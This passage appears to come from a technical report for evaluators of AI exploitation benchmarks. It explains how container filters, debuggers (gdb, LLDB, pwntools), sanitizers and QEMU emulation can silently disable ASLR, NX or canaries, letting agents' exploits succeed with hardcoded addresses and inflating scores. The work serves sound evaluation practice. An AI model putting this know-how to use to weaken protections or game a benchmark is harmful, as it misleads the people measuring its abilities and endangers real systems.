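Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters the system calls a process may make. Docker applies a default seccomp profile to every container unless the user overrides it. The profile refuses all calls that it doesn't list, and for `personality` it also checks the argument. A copy of the profile's source code kept by Fuchsia, Google's operating system project, admits exactly five values:

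| Argument | Meaning | Effect on the four dangerous flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0 | Ordinary Linux, no flags | Clears them |
| 0x0008 | Report a 32-bit processor type | Clears them |
| 0x20000 | Report a kernel version beginning with 2.6 | Clears them |
| 0x20008 | Both of the above | Clears them |
| 0xffffffff | Return the current value | None |

Cormack, who wrote the original rule at Docker, admitted only 0x0, 0x0008 and 0xffffffff.

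`ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` is 0x40000, which is not in the table. The filter compares the whole number, so combining the flag with a permitted value, as in 0x40008, also fails. The call returns a "not permitted" error, and `setarch -R` exits without starting the target. By default, a process inside a Docker container can therefore turn ASLR back on for its children but cannot turn it off.

Docker says the rule is meant to keep containers from enabling BSD emulation, which it describes as "not inherently dangerous, but poorly tested". Docker did not design it to protect ASLR, and someone who relaxes the rule after reading that explanation has no warning that address randomization depends on it.

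A system call filter also does not clear personality flags that a process already has. This seldom matters with Docker, because a background service starts the containers and `setarch -R docker run` affects only the client command. Podman doesn't need such a service and starts containers as descendants of its own command. A container started with Podman from a shell without ASLR should therefore also run without it, even under a strict filter, unless the software that starts the container resets the personality.

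### How the flag becomes available again

Docker's option `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined` removes the seccomp filter, and `--privileged` removes it along with most other isolation. A custom profile can also allow more `personality` values. These settings don't turn ASLR off themselves, but they let a program inside the container do so, so a `setarch -R` command that used to fail in a start script now works.

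People usually remove the seccomp filter to get a debugger running. In *Running LLDB in a container*, a thread on an LLVM forum, a developer found that the debugger LLDB could not launch a program in Docker and gave the error "personality set failed". Running the container with `seccomp=unconfined` fixed the error, but it also lets every program in the container switch off ASLR for its children. Another participant suggested telling LLDB not to disable ASLR. This also worked, and the developer preferred it because they did not control Docker's security settings.

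Unlike Docker, Kubernetes runs a pod without a seccomp filter unless the pod's specification includes one or the administrator has enabled `seccompDefault` on the node, according to the Kubernetes documentation. This affects the start script with the forgotten `setarch -R`. Under Docker on the laptop of the script's author, the command fails and the author notices. If the script falls back to a plain launch when the command fails, the target starts with ASLR on and the author may not notice. On a Kubernetes cluster with default settings, the same command succeeds, and the target that produces the published score runs without ASLR. An evaluator can prevent this by requesting the `RuntimeDefault` profile for each pod, which applies the container software's default filter.

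An administrator can also reopen the call for many users at once. Stapleton, in *disable-aslr-nerc*, does this on an OpenShift cluster for systems courses whose students use gdb inside Jupyter notebooks. The solution has three parts:

1. A privileged program copies a custom profile that permits `personality` to every present and future node.
2. A cluster security rule tells pods to use that profile.
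3. A script watches one namespace (a named division of the cluster) and applies the rule to every present and future service account in it, which are the identities that pods run under.

This work is careful and states its purpose, and it limits the permission to the namespace used for notebooks. But new pods there get the permission automatically, so an exploitation test later run in that namespace lacks the Docker-style restriction on setting the flag. Stapleton includes a test that starts a program under gdb 100 times and passes if the program's address never changes. An evaluator who wants ASLR on could start the target repeatedly without gdb and require its address to change.

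### What a container's configuration can request

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all pass a configuration file to a low-level program that starts the container. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) runtime specification defines the file's format, which includes a `personality` entry with two fields. One selects either ordinary Linux or the variant that reports a 32-bit processor. The other is a list of flags, but the specification does not yet define any, so there is no standard way to request `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` in a container's configuration.

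Using the entry can even restore ASLR. The `personality` call replaces the whole value, so if software handles a request for ordinary Linux by passing 0x0, it also clears any flags the container would have inherited.

Other entries in the same file matter more. One contains the seccomp filter, and a container without that entry has no filter. Another sets resource limits, which can include an unlimited stack. Anyone reviewing a container's configuration for ASLR should check both entries as well as `personality`.

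### Tools that set the flag themselves

pwntools is a Python library that many people use to write exploits and to build security exercises. Its function for starting a local program has an `aslr` option, which is on by default. Setting it to false makes the library set `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` and remove the stack limit before it launches the program. The second step covers the old 32-bit case. A script's author can also switch the default for a whole script by adding the word `NOASLR` on the command line or setting an environment variable, `PWNLIB_NOASLR`.

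An agent that uses the option on its own copy of the program does not affect the score, and the option cannot change a target that the agent reaches only over a network. But if the harness uses pwntools to launch the target, an environment variable left in a container image from development would turn ASLR off for every target, and nothing in the harness's code would show it.

pwntools also ignores the result of the `personality` call. Under Docker's default profile the call fails, the library carries on, and the program runs with ASLR although the script asked for none. This could affect an evaluator who wants to compare results with ASLR on and off. If both sets of runs use the default profile, both have ASLR, and the comparison will suggest that it makes no difference.

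Sanitizers can set the flag with no instruction from anyone. Newer versions of ThreadSanitizer do so by design: if the host uses more random bits than they can handle, they restart the program without ASLR. The restart happens inside the program, before its main code runs:

1. The sanitizer checks whether the memory it needs for its own records is free.
2. If it isn't, the sanitizer reads the current personality and adds `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`.
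3. The process then execs its own file again and receives a fixed layout.

ThreadSanitizer can restart a program with ASLR disabled, and it prints a message about this only if the user has raised its verbosity level. Recent versions of MemorySanitizer, which looks for uses of uninitialized memory, can do the same. The restarted process keeps the personality flag that disables ASLR, so any program it launches also runs without ASLR, even if that program contains no sanitizer. A test server built with ThreadSanitizer could therefore remove ASLR from an ordinary target that it starts for each connection.

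Docker's default profile makes this failure visible because it blocks the sanitizer's attempt to set the flag, and the program aborts with an error containing `personality`. Developers who search for that error will find advice to run the container with `seccomp=unconfined`, which lets the program start but without ASLR. Lowering `vm.mmap_rnd_bits` on the host also lets it start, and leaves the target with 28 random bits instead of none. Building without the sanitizer is the better fix for a target that is supposed to represent a protected program.

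## Debuggers that turn off address randomization

gdb, the standard debugger on Linux, sets `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` on every program it starts, unless the user changes a setting called `disable-randomization`. The setting is on by default, so people who have never heard of it debug programs that have no ASLR. Its name is also easy to misread, because `set disable-randomization off` is the command that leaves ASLR on. In a 2018 exchange between gdb developers, one had to ask another which way round it worked.

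### Why gdb has this default

In *Disable child VMA randomizations*, Kratochvil (2008) proposed the setting because it makes runs easier to reproduce and keeps addresses from one debugging session valid in the next. A developer who finds a corrupted object can restart the program and watch the same address to see what overwrites it.

Kratochvil also warned that some bugs depend on particular addresses and may never appear in a fixed layout. To catch them, the proposed manual text advised running the program many times with randomization on. Kratochvil had no real example but suggested a program that mishandles an address containing a zero byte. Zero bytes can also affect whether an exploit works, because many functions that copy text stop at one. In a fixed layout, the address of a given object has a zero byte in the wrong place either on every run or on none.

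The first draft of the help text named `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`. A reviewer, Eli Zaretskii, asked what that would mean to an ordinary gdb user, and Kratochvil removed the name. The revised text was easier to read, but it did not indicate that the mechanism is an inherited flag.

### What happens before the program starts

The current source of GDB handles the flag in these steps:

1. gdb reads its own personality.
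2. If `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` is absent, gdb adds it to its own personality and remembers the old value.
3. gdb checks that the change took effect. If it didn't, gdb prints a warning that begins "Error disabling address space randomization".
4. gdb starts the program, which inherits whatever personality gdb now has.
5. gdb restores its own old personality.

Because of the last step, a program that gdb starts later with the setting changed does not pick up a leftover flag.

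If step 3 fails, the program still starts, but with ASLR on. When the change succeeds, gdb prints nothing, so users see a message about randomization only when it is still on.

Turning the setting off makes gdb skip these steps, but it doesn't clear a flag that was already set. If gdb is started from a shell without ASLR, the debugged program has no ASLR either, even after `set disable-randomization off`. `show disable-randomization` reports gdb's setting, not the state of the process. Cook instead read the process's flags from `/proc/PID/personality` and found 00040000 with the default setting and 00000000 after changing the setting.

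### Starting a program, attaching to one, and gdbserver

gdb can also attach to a process that is already running. The kernel chose that process's layout at launch, so attaching doesn't change it. Readers of Cook's post argued about this, and Cook replied that attaching gives a better view of a program's real environment. The protection lasts only until someone types `run`, because gdb then starts a new copy of the program with its usual default.

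*Command aslr*, part of the manual for GEF, a gdb extension popular in security work, warns that the `aslr` command cannot affect a process that was already running when gdb attached to it. It says the only way to disable randomization for such a process is to set `randomize_va_space` to 0. That is wrong, or at best incomplete, because the running process would keep its random layout.

gdbserver is a small program that runs next to the target and takes commands from a copy of gdb elsewhere, often on another machine. It originally left ASLR alone. Weigand, in *Address space randomization*, asked for the same feature as in gdb because randomization was causing spurious failures in the debugger's own tests. gdbserver now disables ASLR by default too.

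If gdbserver starts the target from its own command line, changing the setting in gdb afterwards is too late because the target already has its layout. One of Cook's readers pointed out that the user must instead start gdbserver with `--no-disable-randomization`. If gdb connects first and then has gdbserver start the program, gdb sends its own setting.

Gdbserver's default of turning off ASLR changed by accident between versions 8.1 and 8.2. Marchi (2018), in *Restore behavior of disabling address randomization by default on GDBserver*, traced the regression to a code cleanup that replaced a variable initialized to 1 with a field initialized to 0, so gdbserver began leaving ASLR on. One of the affected tests failed only on systems whose compilers produce PIE programs by default, because the address of a non-PIE program's code is the same either way. A debugger's default can differ between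 versions, so an evaluator should set the option explicitly.

### LLDB and the tools built around gdb

LLDB, the debugger of the LLVM compiler project, also disables ASLR by default. An early version accepted the option to disable ASLR on Linux but left it enabled, according to the bug report *LLDB lies about --disable-aslr and leaves ASLR enabled*. Fiala, who answered the report, planned to add the missing support and favored disabling ASLR by default on Linux.

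LLDB's developers treat turning off address randomization (ASLR) as a convenience. In *Running LLDB in a container*, one developer wrote that it helps people who debug the same program repeatedly, and another wrote that LLDB can't guarantee ASLR is off and shouldn't rely on it. Apple's mobile devices ignore LLDB's request to turn ASLR off, and the developers had never traced a test failure to that. They changed LLDB's own test suite to leave ASLR on.

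pwntools, the exploit-writing library, reverses gdb's default. Its function for starting a program under a debugger launches gdbserver, and the source of Pwntools adds `--no-disable-randomization` unless the user has turned the library's `aslr` option off. In that case it prints a warning, "Debugging process with ASLR disabled". An agent that debugs through pwntools therefore sees random addresses, while an agent that types `gdb ./target` in the same container may see fixed ones. For programs built for another processor, the same function starts the QEMU emulator instead and doesn't pass this option at all.

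pwndbg, another gdb extension, has an `aslr` command that displays or changes the state. According to pwndbg's *Command* page, a change takes effect when the target starts, so switching it in the middle of a session doesn't alter the current process.

| Tool that starts the program | Default | To leave ASLR as it was |
|---|---|---|
| gdb | Turns ASLR off | `set disable-randomization off` |
| gdbserver | Turns ASLR off | `--no-disable-randomization` |
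| LLDB | Turns ASLR off | `settings set target.disable-aslr false` |
| pwntools, through gdbserver | Leaves ASLR as it was | Nothing needed |

### How a container reverses the default

Docker's default filter blocks the `personality` value that gdb needs to turn off ASLR. gdb then prints a warning and runs the program with ASLR still on. The same command on the same file therefore turns off ASLR on an ordinary Linux machine but not in a default Docker container.

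Unlike gdb, LLDB does not start the target when the call is refused. In LLVM's *ProcessLauncherPosixFork.cpp*, the process that is about to become the target first tries to set the flag, and if the call fails, it writes an error and exits. Temirgaleev (2026) tested debugger extensions for the LuaJIT language runtime in a Docker container with Ubuntu 24.04. There, gdb printed only the warning, while LLDB reported "personality set failed" and would not continue. The proposed fix was to tell LLDB not to disable ASLR. LLVM's *Set disableASLR to False for tests* (2024) made the same change to the tests for lldb-dap, the component that connects LLDB to code editors, after they failed in Docker for this reason.

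| Where the debugger starts the target | gdb | LLDB |
|---|---|---|
| Linux machine without a filter | No ASLR, no message | No ASLR, no message |
| Docker with its default filter | ASLR on, with a warning | Target does not start |
| Docker with `seccomp=unconfined` | No ASLR, no message | No ASLR, no message |
| Kubernetes pod without a filter | No ASLR, no message | No ASLR, no message |

(The table assumes that the host's `randomize_va_space` is 2 and that nothing has set the flag already.)

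LLDB's error is a nuisance to developers, but it is safer for measurement because someone has to make a decision before the target can run. gdb's warning can lead people to remove a working protection. In *GDB breakpoints don't work, "Error disabling address space randomization"*, a thread on Docker's user forum, the reply was to run the container with `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined`, which had worked for the person who answered.

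The advice to remove Docker's system call filter treats two separate problems as one. On older kernels, the filter blocked `ptrace`, the system call a debugger uses to control another process, so breakpoints didn't work. The filter also restricts `personality`, which gdb uses to turn off ASLR, but breakpoints work without that call. Removing the filter allows both calls, so breakpoints work and gdb's warning disappears, but the program loses ASLR. Docker's narrower `--cap-add=SYS_PTRACE` option permits tracing but keeps the restriction on `personality`. With that option, gdb works and still warns that it couldn't disable ASLR, which is the result evaluators want if they are testing with ASLR on.

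Whether gdb could disable ASLR once also depended on where it was built. Burgess (2018), in *Disable address space randomization for a test*, compiled gdb in an ordinary Docker container and tested it in privileged ones. The build process had tried to set the flag and failed, so it treated the flag as unsupported and omitted the code for disabling ASLR. The resulting debugger left ASLR on even in containers that would have permitted the change. The current source includes that code without this build-time check.

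### When the scored target runs under a debugger

Suppose a harness starts its target under gdb to record where the program crashes. The target is a 64-bit x86 PIE program, and a function useful to an attacker is 0x1a40 bytes from its start. The evaluator removed the container's filter after seeing gdb's warning. The addresses below are illustrative, except for 0x555555554000, which is the base address Linux uses for such a program when randomization is off.

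| Launch | Function's address under gdb without the filter | Function's address without a debugger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x555555555a40 | 0x55d3c8e02a40 |
| 2 | 0x555555555a40 | 0x5603197fba40 |
| 3 | 0x555555555a40 | 0x5592e407da40 |

An agent can read the first address from its own copy in gdb and write it into the exploit as a constant. The exploit then works on the scored target on the first attempt and after every reset. On a properly randomized target with 28 random bits, the same constant would be right about once in 268 million launches. The harness records a success against ASLR even though the agent never had to leak an address, which is often a large part of the work.

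The score is too high, but the usual checks don't show why. The host's `randomize_va_space` is 2, the file is PIE, and the agent used the intended bug to capture a genuine flag. But the exploit contains a full, constant address for the program's code, which should make a reviewer suspicious if the exploit neither leaked an address nor made a great many guesses.

With Docker's default filter, the same harness would have tested ASLR correctly. Starting the target normally and attaching gdb afterwards is more reliable, as is examining a core dump (a copy of the process's memory at the time of a crash). If the harness has to start the target under gdb, it should turn `disable-randomization` off first.

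### When only the agent's own copy lacks ASLR

Suppose the harness starts the target without a debugger and ASLR works as intended. The agent has the same binary in its own container, where gdb can disable randomization. It sees 0x555555555a40 on every run and writes an exploit that relies on that address. The exploit succeeds in all ten local attempts, but every attempt against the real target crashes the program.

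The agent can't tell from a crash what went wrong. It may suspect a different library version, a network problem or a mistake in the input, and each takes time to rule out. If the agent has two hours, gets its exploit working locally after 70 minutes and spends 30 more investigating the wrong causes, it has 20 minutes left to find an address leak. The recorded failure may then reflect the time limit more than the agent's ability to defeat ASLR.

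Wang and colleagues' benchmark also has a two-hour limit. In their main runs, which had the mitigations off, successful attempts took an average of 55 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview and 50 for GPT-5.5, so a typical success had about an hour left. Exploits that must also defeat ASLR probably take longer, which would leave less time for such a detour.

This mismatch can lower a score, but it can't create a false success, because the process that holds the flag still has its protections. It is also partly realistic, since human attackers face the same difference between their debugger and a remote machine, and knowing gdb's default is part of the skill. The stronger reason to control it is to keep results comparable between laboratories. If one laboratory runs its agents under Docker's default filter and another removes the filter, the first laboratory's agents see random addresses in gdb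 and the second's see fixed ones, although both laboratories report the same benchmark with the same target.

The agent's copy in gdb can also be randomized when the target isn't. This happens if the harness turns ASLR off for the target process alone and the agent's container has the default filter. The agent may then spend time on an address leak that it doesn't need. Turning ASLR off through the host's setting avoids this if both containers are on that host.

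Addresses can differ between two processes even without ASLR. Linux stores a program's arguments and environment variables at the top of the stack, so a longer environment moves everything below it on the stack. According to the GDB manual, a program receives both from whatever starts it, and GDB normally starts programs through a shell, whose startup files can change the environment. An exploit that relies on a hardcoded stack address may therefore fail outside the debugger even when one that relies on a hardcoded code address works.

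An evaluator can remove most of these differences by giving the agent the target's actual launch script, as Wang and colleagues do, and by putting `set disable-randomization off` in gdb's startup file whenever the target has ASLR. The agent can still turn ASLR off for convenience, but it will know that it has done so.

### Published examples

Published transcripts show parts of this mismatch, but it is hard to find a complete case in which an exploit works in gdb and then fails on the scored target because of ASLR.

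*CREBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which models reverse-engineer programs that use cryptography. In one gdb session it includes, the agent set a breakpoint at 0x1010e0, an address from a disassembler's view of the file, and gdb could not insert it. The agent concluded that the program was PIE and that ASLR would move its addresses. Yet in the same step, it issued a command that read memory at addresses such as 0x555555558150 before printing the program's memory map. The reads succeeded because the addresses matched the fixed base that Linux uses without randomization. Relying on that base did no harm in a task about understanding the program, but it would fail against a separate, randomized target.

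An agent in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) avoided reusing absolute addresses from its debugger. Its gdb session showed the Linux kernel starting at the default address, 0xffffffff81000000, but in the scored run the kernel started at 0xffffffffb7800000. The only value the agent took from gdb was the distance between two kernel locations, which is the same in both runs. It combined that distance with an address leaked during the scored run. `disable-randomization` doesn't control the kernel's own address, so the cause differs from that in an ordinary program, but the agent likewise had to work out which values from gdb it could reuse.

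The mismatch could matter in *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), where agents get vulnerable and patched programs without source code and debug them with gdb in one container while the target runs in another. The best agent exploited 20 of 100 targets. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt those 20 with PIE, stack canaries and other hardening, it exploited two. With PIE the program's own code can move too, so a misleading debugger would do the most harm in the hardened runs. But the rebuild added several protections at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop, if any, came from addresses that were valid only in the debugger.

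## QEMU user-mode emulation: what the emulator does not reproduce

Some exploitation targets are built for a processor that the evaluator's machine doesn't have, such as the Arm or MIPS chip in a home router. QEMU's user-mode emulation can run a single program of this kind on an ordinary Linux machine by translating its instructions. It needs no second operating system, so it starts quickly and fits in a container. However, QEMU loads the program itself, bypassing the part of the kernel that provides ASLR, and adds no random offset to the addresses it chooses.

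### How QEMU loads a program

When a harness runs `qemu-aarch64 ./target` on an x86 server, Linux launches `qemu-aarch64`, an ordinary x86 program, and applies its usual launch steps to it, including loading it at random addresses. The kernel treats the target only as a data file that QEMU opens.

QEMU then repeats much of the kernel's work for the target, called the guest program. According to a comment in its source, QEMU's loader is the kernel's own loading code, "ported into user space". QEMU maps the guest program into memory, gives it a stack and starts the user-space loader, which loads the shared libraries. QEMU then translates the guest's instructions in blocks and runs the translations. When the guest makes a system call, QEMU adjusts the arguments for differences such as byte order and makes the equivalent call to the host's kernel.

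An address in the guest and the matching address in the QEMU process differ by a constant:

host address = guest address + `guest_base`

QEMU first tries a `guest_base` of zero. If something else occupies the memory it needs, QEMU looks for the next suitable gap. Host ASLR can change `guest_base` by putting a shared library "somewhere inconvenient", in the words of an old comment in QEMU's code. But an exploit against the guest program uses guest addresses, which stay the same.

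The table shows three launches of an arm64 PIE program with a useful function 0x1a40 bytes from its start. The first column of addresses is illustrative. The second uses QEMU's base address for arm64 programs as of mid-2023.

| Launch | QEMU's own code | The function in the guest program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x55d0a3c41000 | 0x5500001a40 |
| 2 | 0x5611e07be000 | 0x5500001a40 |
| 3 | 0x557f92d05000 | 0x5500001a40 |

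ASLR randomizes the emulator's code, not the program it runs. Someone who looks at the process from the host will see the emulator's code move on every launch and may mistake this for ASLR working on the emulated program.

### Where each region goes

QEMU's start-up code sets one preset address for PIE programs and another for libraries. The most common values are two thirds and one third of the way through the guest's address space. The loader then treats each region as follows:

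- **Program code.** A PIE program goes to its preset address. This is a request, not a command, so the program can land elsewhere if that memory is taken, but QEMU does not move it on purpose.
- **Libraries.** The first free space at or after the library address holds the user-space loader, and later mappings follow from there.
- **Stack.** QEMU maps the stack like any other block of memory, with no random offset. Its size can depend on the host's stack limit, so a different limit may move it.
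- **Heap.** It begins on the first page after the program, without the random offset that Linux can add.

QEMU's loader defines the name `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`, but the code that places these regions checks neither that flag nor `randomize_va_space`. If an evaluator ran the same emulated target with the host's setting at 0 and then at 2, neither run would have ASLR. The two success rates could be equal, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that ASLR doesn't hinder the agent.

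The preset addresses have changed for reasons other than security. Deller (2023), in *linux-user*, proposed separate bases for PIE programs and libraries, partly so that ThreadSanitizer would work again. The patch removes the older scheme, which used a single base for each kind of guest: 0x5500000000 for arm64, 0x4000000000 for other 64-bit programs, and 0xe0000000 for most 32-bit programs on a 64-bit host. An exploit with a hardcoded address can therefore stop working after a QEMU upgrade, and an evaluator might mistake this for the effect of a mitigation.

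### Non-executable memory before version 7.2

The host's processor enforces NX for programs that run on it directly, but it cannot do so for an emulated guest because it never executes the guest's memory. *linux-user* (Henderson, 2020) explains that the host only needs to read the guest's code pages to translate them. The processor executes QEMU's translation, which is stored in a separate area that has to be executable. If an attacker redirects the guest to injected data, QEMU translates the data and runs the result unless it first checks the guest's permissions.

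For years, QEMU's user mode recorded which guest pages were executable but did not check that record when fetching instructions. Henderson, in *accel/tcg*, found that the function responsible for this check was "a no-op, simply returning addr". An emulated program could therefore run code from its stack even if the program had a correct stack marking and QEMU listed the stack as non-executable.

Henderson's patches made QEMU's user-mode emulation enforce non-executable memory in 2022. *tcg patch queue*, which Henderson submitted that September, has the summary "Respect PROT_EXEC in user-only mode" and adds tests that try to run code from non-executable memory. It also includes a related fix by Leoshkevich (2022). QEMU reuses its translations of a program's code, so if a program ran code from a page and then made that page non-executable, QEMU could keep running the old translation. The fix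 discards the translations when the page's permissions change.

The same collection made QEMU follow the stack marking in the program's file, so a program marked as needing an executable stack now gets one and a program marked otherwise doesn't. Henderson (2022), in *linux-user*, labelled that change for QEMU 7.2. In the committed version, 32-bit x86 programs with no marking get an executable stack by default. Linux makes all readable memory in these programs executable, so QEMU is stricter than a real machine in this case.

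QEMU may also be stricter than a real MIPS kernel. In a 2016 exchange that Henderson quotes in *oslib-posix*, the QEMU developer Peter Maydell noted that the MIPS kernel treated the stack as executable even if the file specified a non-executable one. An agent that attacks old router software under a recent QEMU may therefore face an NX protection that the router lacked, and its score could understate its ability to exploit the router.

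Ubuntu 22.04 still packages QEMU 6.2, which predates the fix, while Debian 12 packages 7.2. Under QEMU 6.2, an attacker can place instructions in a buffer whose address never changes and then run them, even if the target appears to have both NX and ASLR.

### A patch that added the missing protections

*Qemu aslr, heapaslr, pie, NX and W^X implementation* (Dliv3, 2019) republishes a patch for QEMU 2.7 that another user, grimmlin, had posted. The changed files date from January 2017. The patch randomizes the addresses of the stack, the heap, PIE programs and new memory mappings. It also adds an NX check and an option that refuses memory that is both writable and executable. The lines it replaces are good evidence that unpatched QEMU 2.7 gave the stack and PIE programs no random offset and ran instructions without checking the page's permissions.

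The patch's NX check works only for Arm and MIPS programs, and only if the user turns it on. Each time a translated block finishes, the patched emulator checks whether the next instruction is in executable memory. The patch turns ASLR on by default, but its ASLR differs from Linux's. The stack has 12 random bits, or 4,096 positions. A PIE program gets about 19 bits, or more than 500,000 positions, compared with Linux's default of 8 bits for 32-bit x86 programs. Unlike Linux, the patch also picks a new address for each library, so an address leaked from one library does not reveal where the others are. A score from the patched emulator could therefore be too low for some targets.

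QEMU's own code still has no equivalent of the patch's address randomization. The table covers the unpatched emulator.

| QEMU version | Random guest addresses | NX enforced | Stack marking followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (2016) | No | No | No |
| 7.1 (2022) | No | No | No |
| 7.2 (2022) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source code of August 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source code of February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

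RELRO is less of a concern, because QEMU passes on the user-space loader's request to make the tables read-only.

### The stack canary and the seed option

Under user-mode emulation, QEMU, rather than the kernel, supplies the 16 random bytes that determine the stack canary. Recent QEMU source code uses a cryptographic random generator for these bytes by default, so the canary changes with each launch and protects the guest as it should.

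QEMU also has a `-seed` option for making runs repeatable. The seed determines the random bytes from which the canary is made, so a program should get the same canary on every launch. An agent can then read the canary in its own copy of the program and reuse it against the target, if both run with the same seed. The compiler's checks are still in the file, and an ordinary overflow still aborts with the usual stack-smashing message, so a reviewer who tests the canary by triggering a crash would find it working.

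QEMU can read the seed from the environment variable `QEMU_RAND_SEED` as well as from the command line. A developer might set this variable in a container image while investigating an intermittent crash. By default QEMU passes its environment to the guest, so any emulated program that the guest starts inherits the seed. A server that launches a new target for each connection would then give every connection the same canary. Removing the variable from the image fixes this.

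### How emulation starts without anyone asking for it

Linux can also start the emulator automatically, without the evaluator typing its name. The kernel's `binfmt_misc` feature lets an administrator register an interpreter for a type of file, which the kernel recognizes by its first bytes. If QEMU is registered for x86 programs on an Arm machine, running `./target` starts QEMU with the target as its input.

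QEMU supports two registration options that make the switch to QEMU smoother. One makes the kernel pass QEMU the program as an already open file. The other gives QEMU the name under which the user launched the program, which QEMU passes on so that the name looks normal from inside the program.

Containers make it common to run programs under QEMU user-mode emulation. A multi-architecture image has a separate build for each processor type under one name, and Docker normally picks the build that matches the machine. If the image has only an x86 build, or if a script contains `--platform linux/amd64`, an Arm machine gets the x86 build. Docker Desktop registers emulators in advance, and on Linux servers people often register them by running a privileged container once. After that, the x86 image starts without further setup. Docker warns about the mismatch only if no platform was explicitly requested.

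One laboratory might run a benchmark's x86 targets under QEMU on rented Arm servers because they are cheaper, while another runs the same files on x86 machines. The targets have PIE, canaries and NX. On every Arm server, `randomize_va_space` is 2 and no process has `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`, but a 64-bit target's load address has no random bits, compared with 28 on the x86 machines. The Arm results could be much higher on tasks where finding an address is the main difficulty, and anyone comparing the two laboratories' agents would attribute the difference to the agents.

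Emulation can also lower an agent's score because it slows programs down, leaving the agent less time, and makes debugging harder. QEMU's user-mode emulator does not implement `ptrace`, so an agent cannot use gdb in the normal way inside an emulated container. QEMU has its own debugging connection, but someone has to enable it when the program starts.

The QEMU version that runs the target may not be the one installed in its image. Container tools usually register QEMU with an option that makes the kernel open the emulator once and reuse that copy for every container. Installing a newer QEMU in the target's image then has no effect, and NX protection depends on the emulator last registered on that machine. `binfmt_misc` registrations normally apply to the whole kernel, so one privileged container can change how every other container runs programs built for other architectures, much as it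 can change `randomize_va_space` for all of them.

The reverse problem arises when host and guest have the same processor type. Mingye Wang, in *Option to constrain linux-user exec() to emulated CPU only*, ran a compiler under x86 emulation on an x86 machine to imitate an old AMD processor. An expected error did not occur, because the compiler's child process ran directly on the host. If an evaluator emulates a server in this way and the server launches the target, the target gets the kernel's real ASLR while the server has fixed addresses. The record of the run may describe both as emulated.

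The simplest safeguard is to remove the `binfmt_misc` registrations from machines that run scored tests. A program built for another architecture then fails with an "exec format error", which someone will notice. If the target has no build for the available hardware, as with much router software, the evaluator can either run it in a full virtual machine, where a guest kernel chooses the memory layout, or report that the target had no ASLR.

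### Rosetta on Apple computers

Docker Desktop on a Mac with an Apple processor can run x86 containers with Rosetta, Apple's translator, instead of QEMU. As with QEMU, Docker's Linux virtual machine recognizes an x86 program and starts Rosetta to translate it for the Arm processor. Rosetta handles only 64-bit x86 programs, so programs for 32-bit x86 and other processor types still need QEMU.

The findings about QEMU may not apply to Rosetta, which is a separate program that loads the guest in its own way. Apple does not publish Rosetta's source code, so an evaluator has to measure how the installed version places memory and enforces NX. Even if Rosetta let the kernel choose every address, that would be an arm64 kernel, which by default randomizes fewer address bits than an x86 server's kernel.

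A checkbox in Docker Desktop's settings switches between the two emulators. The image and the launch command stay the same, so two people with the same model of Mac can test the same target under different emulators without realizing it. If a reference exploit that relies on a fixed address works on the task author's Mac during validation, the author may publish the task as solvable with ASLR on, although ASLR was off during that test.

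### What QEMU promises

QEMU's developers do not claim that user-mode emulation is secure. QEMU's *Security* page distinguishes virtualization, where the processor runs guest code directly with hardware support, from emulation, where QEMU translates the code. Users of emulation "must not rely on QEMU to provide guest isolation or any security guarantees". The project treats bugs in emulation as ordinary bugs and explains that much of the code predates its current security requirements.

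This policy is mainly about whether a guest can escape into the host, so a fault like the missing NX check would not count as a security bug. An evaluator who follows only security announcements would not hear about it.

According to a comment in QEMU's loader, the guest's address space "is not isolated" unless QEMU reserves a range for it. By default, QEMU does this for 32-bit guests on 64-bit hosts but not for 64-bit guests. Without the reservation, the guest shares an address space with the emulator's own code and data, which would not exist on real hardware. An exploit that can write to any address might then succeed by corrupting QEMU instead of the target. An agent could capture a genuine flag this way, but a reviewer would learn little about the target from it, so reviewers should check which memory the exploit overwrote.

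### Protections built into the processor

Some newer mitigations depend on processor features. Pointer authentication adds a cryptographic signature to a pointer, such as a return address, so the program can detect if it has been changed. Memory tagging gives each small piece of memory a tag and stops accesses through a pointer whose tag doesn't match. A shadow stack keeps a second, protected copy of return addresses. Under emulation, the processor is software, so these protections exist only if QEMU simulates them and the emulated processor model includes them.

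Branch target identification (BTI), an Arm protection that limits where indirect jumps may land, is one mitigation that QEMU may not reproduce. QEMU's loader applies BTI at launch if the program file contains a BTI note and the emulated processor supports the feature. If the processor model lacks BTI, the program starts normally without it. This is deliberate, because programs marked for BTI are also meant to run on older processors. However, an evaluator who inspects the file will find the BTI note even when BTI is not enforced.

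The processor model can change without a change to the test. QEMU picks a default model unless the user selects one with the `-cpu` option or the `QEMU_CPU` environment variable. QEMU's *Linux user for 7.2 patches* changed the default from the basic models `qemu32` and `qemu64` to `max`, which enables every feature that QEMU can emulate. An upgrade can therefore add processor features that the real device doesn't have, and an exploit may be harder to carry out in the upgraded emulator than on the device. Selecting a model that matches the device avoids both the unnoticed change and the extra features.

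A simulated processor feature may also depend on the operating system. On x86, for example, the kernel has to set up a shadow stack for each thread, so a user-mode emulator would have to reproduce that step as well as the processor's instructions. A feature may therefore appear in the list of emulated processor features without protecting the target.

Researchers studying new processors often have no alternative to emulation. Schreyer (2026) studied CHERI in *CHERI under Fault Injection*. CHERI is an experimental design in which every pointer carries bounds and permissions that the processor checks on each access. Schreyer modified QEMU to flip single bits in this information or to skip a check, imitating a physical attack on the chip. Buffer overflows, control-flow hijacking, data-only attacks and use-after-free attacks all succeeded with one or two such faults.

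Schreyer's experiments used full-system emulation, not user mode, and ASLR was not active by default in that configuration. The thesis states this, gives the exact launch command, and lists disabled ASLR among its assumptions about the attacker. Evaluators should report any protection that the environment leaves off in the same way. The launch command doesn't mention ASLR, so without those statements readers might have assumed it was on.

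Schreyer presents the fault counts as lower bounds because a physical attacker would find it hard to hit exactly the right bit. ASLR was missing, so the counts also exclude the work of finding a leak, which an attack that needs a specific address might require with ASLR on.

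## Virtual machines, snapshots and fork servers that repeat one memory layout

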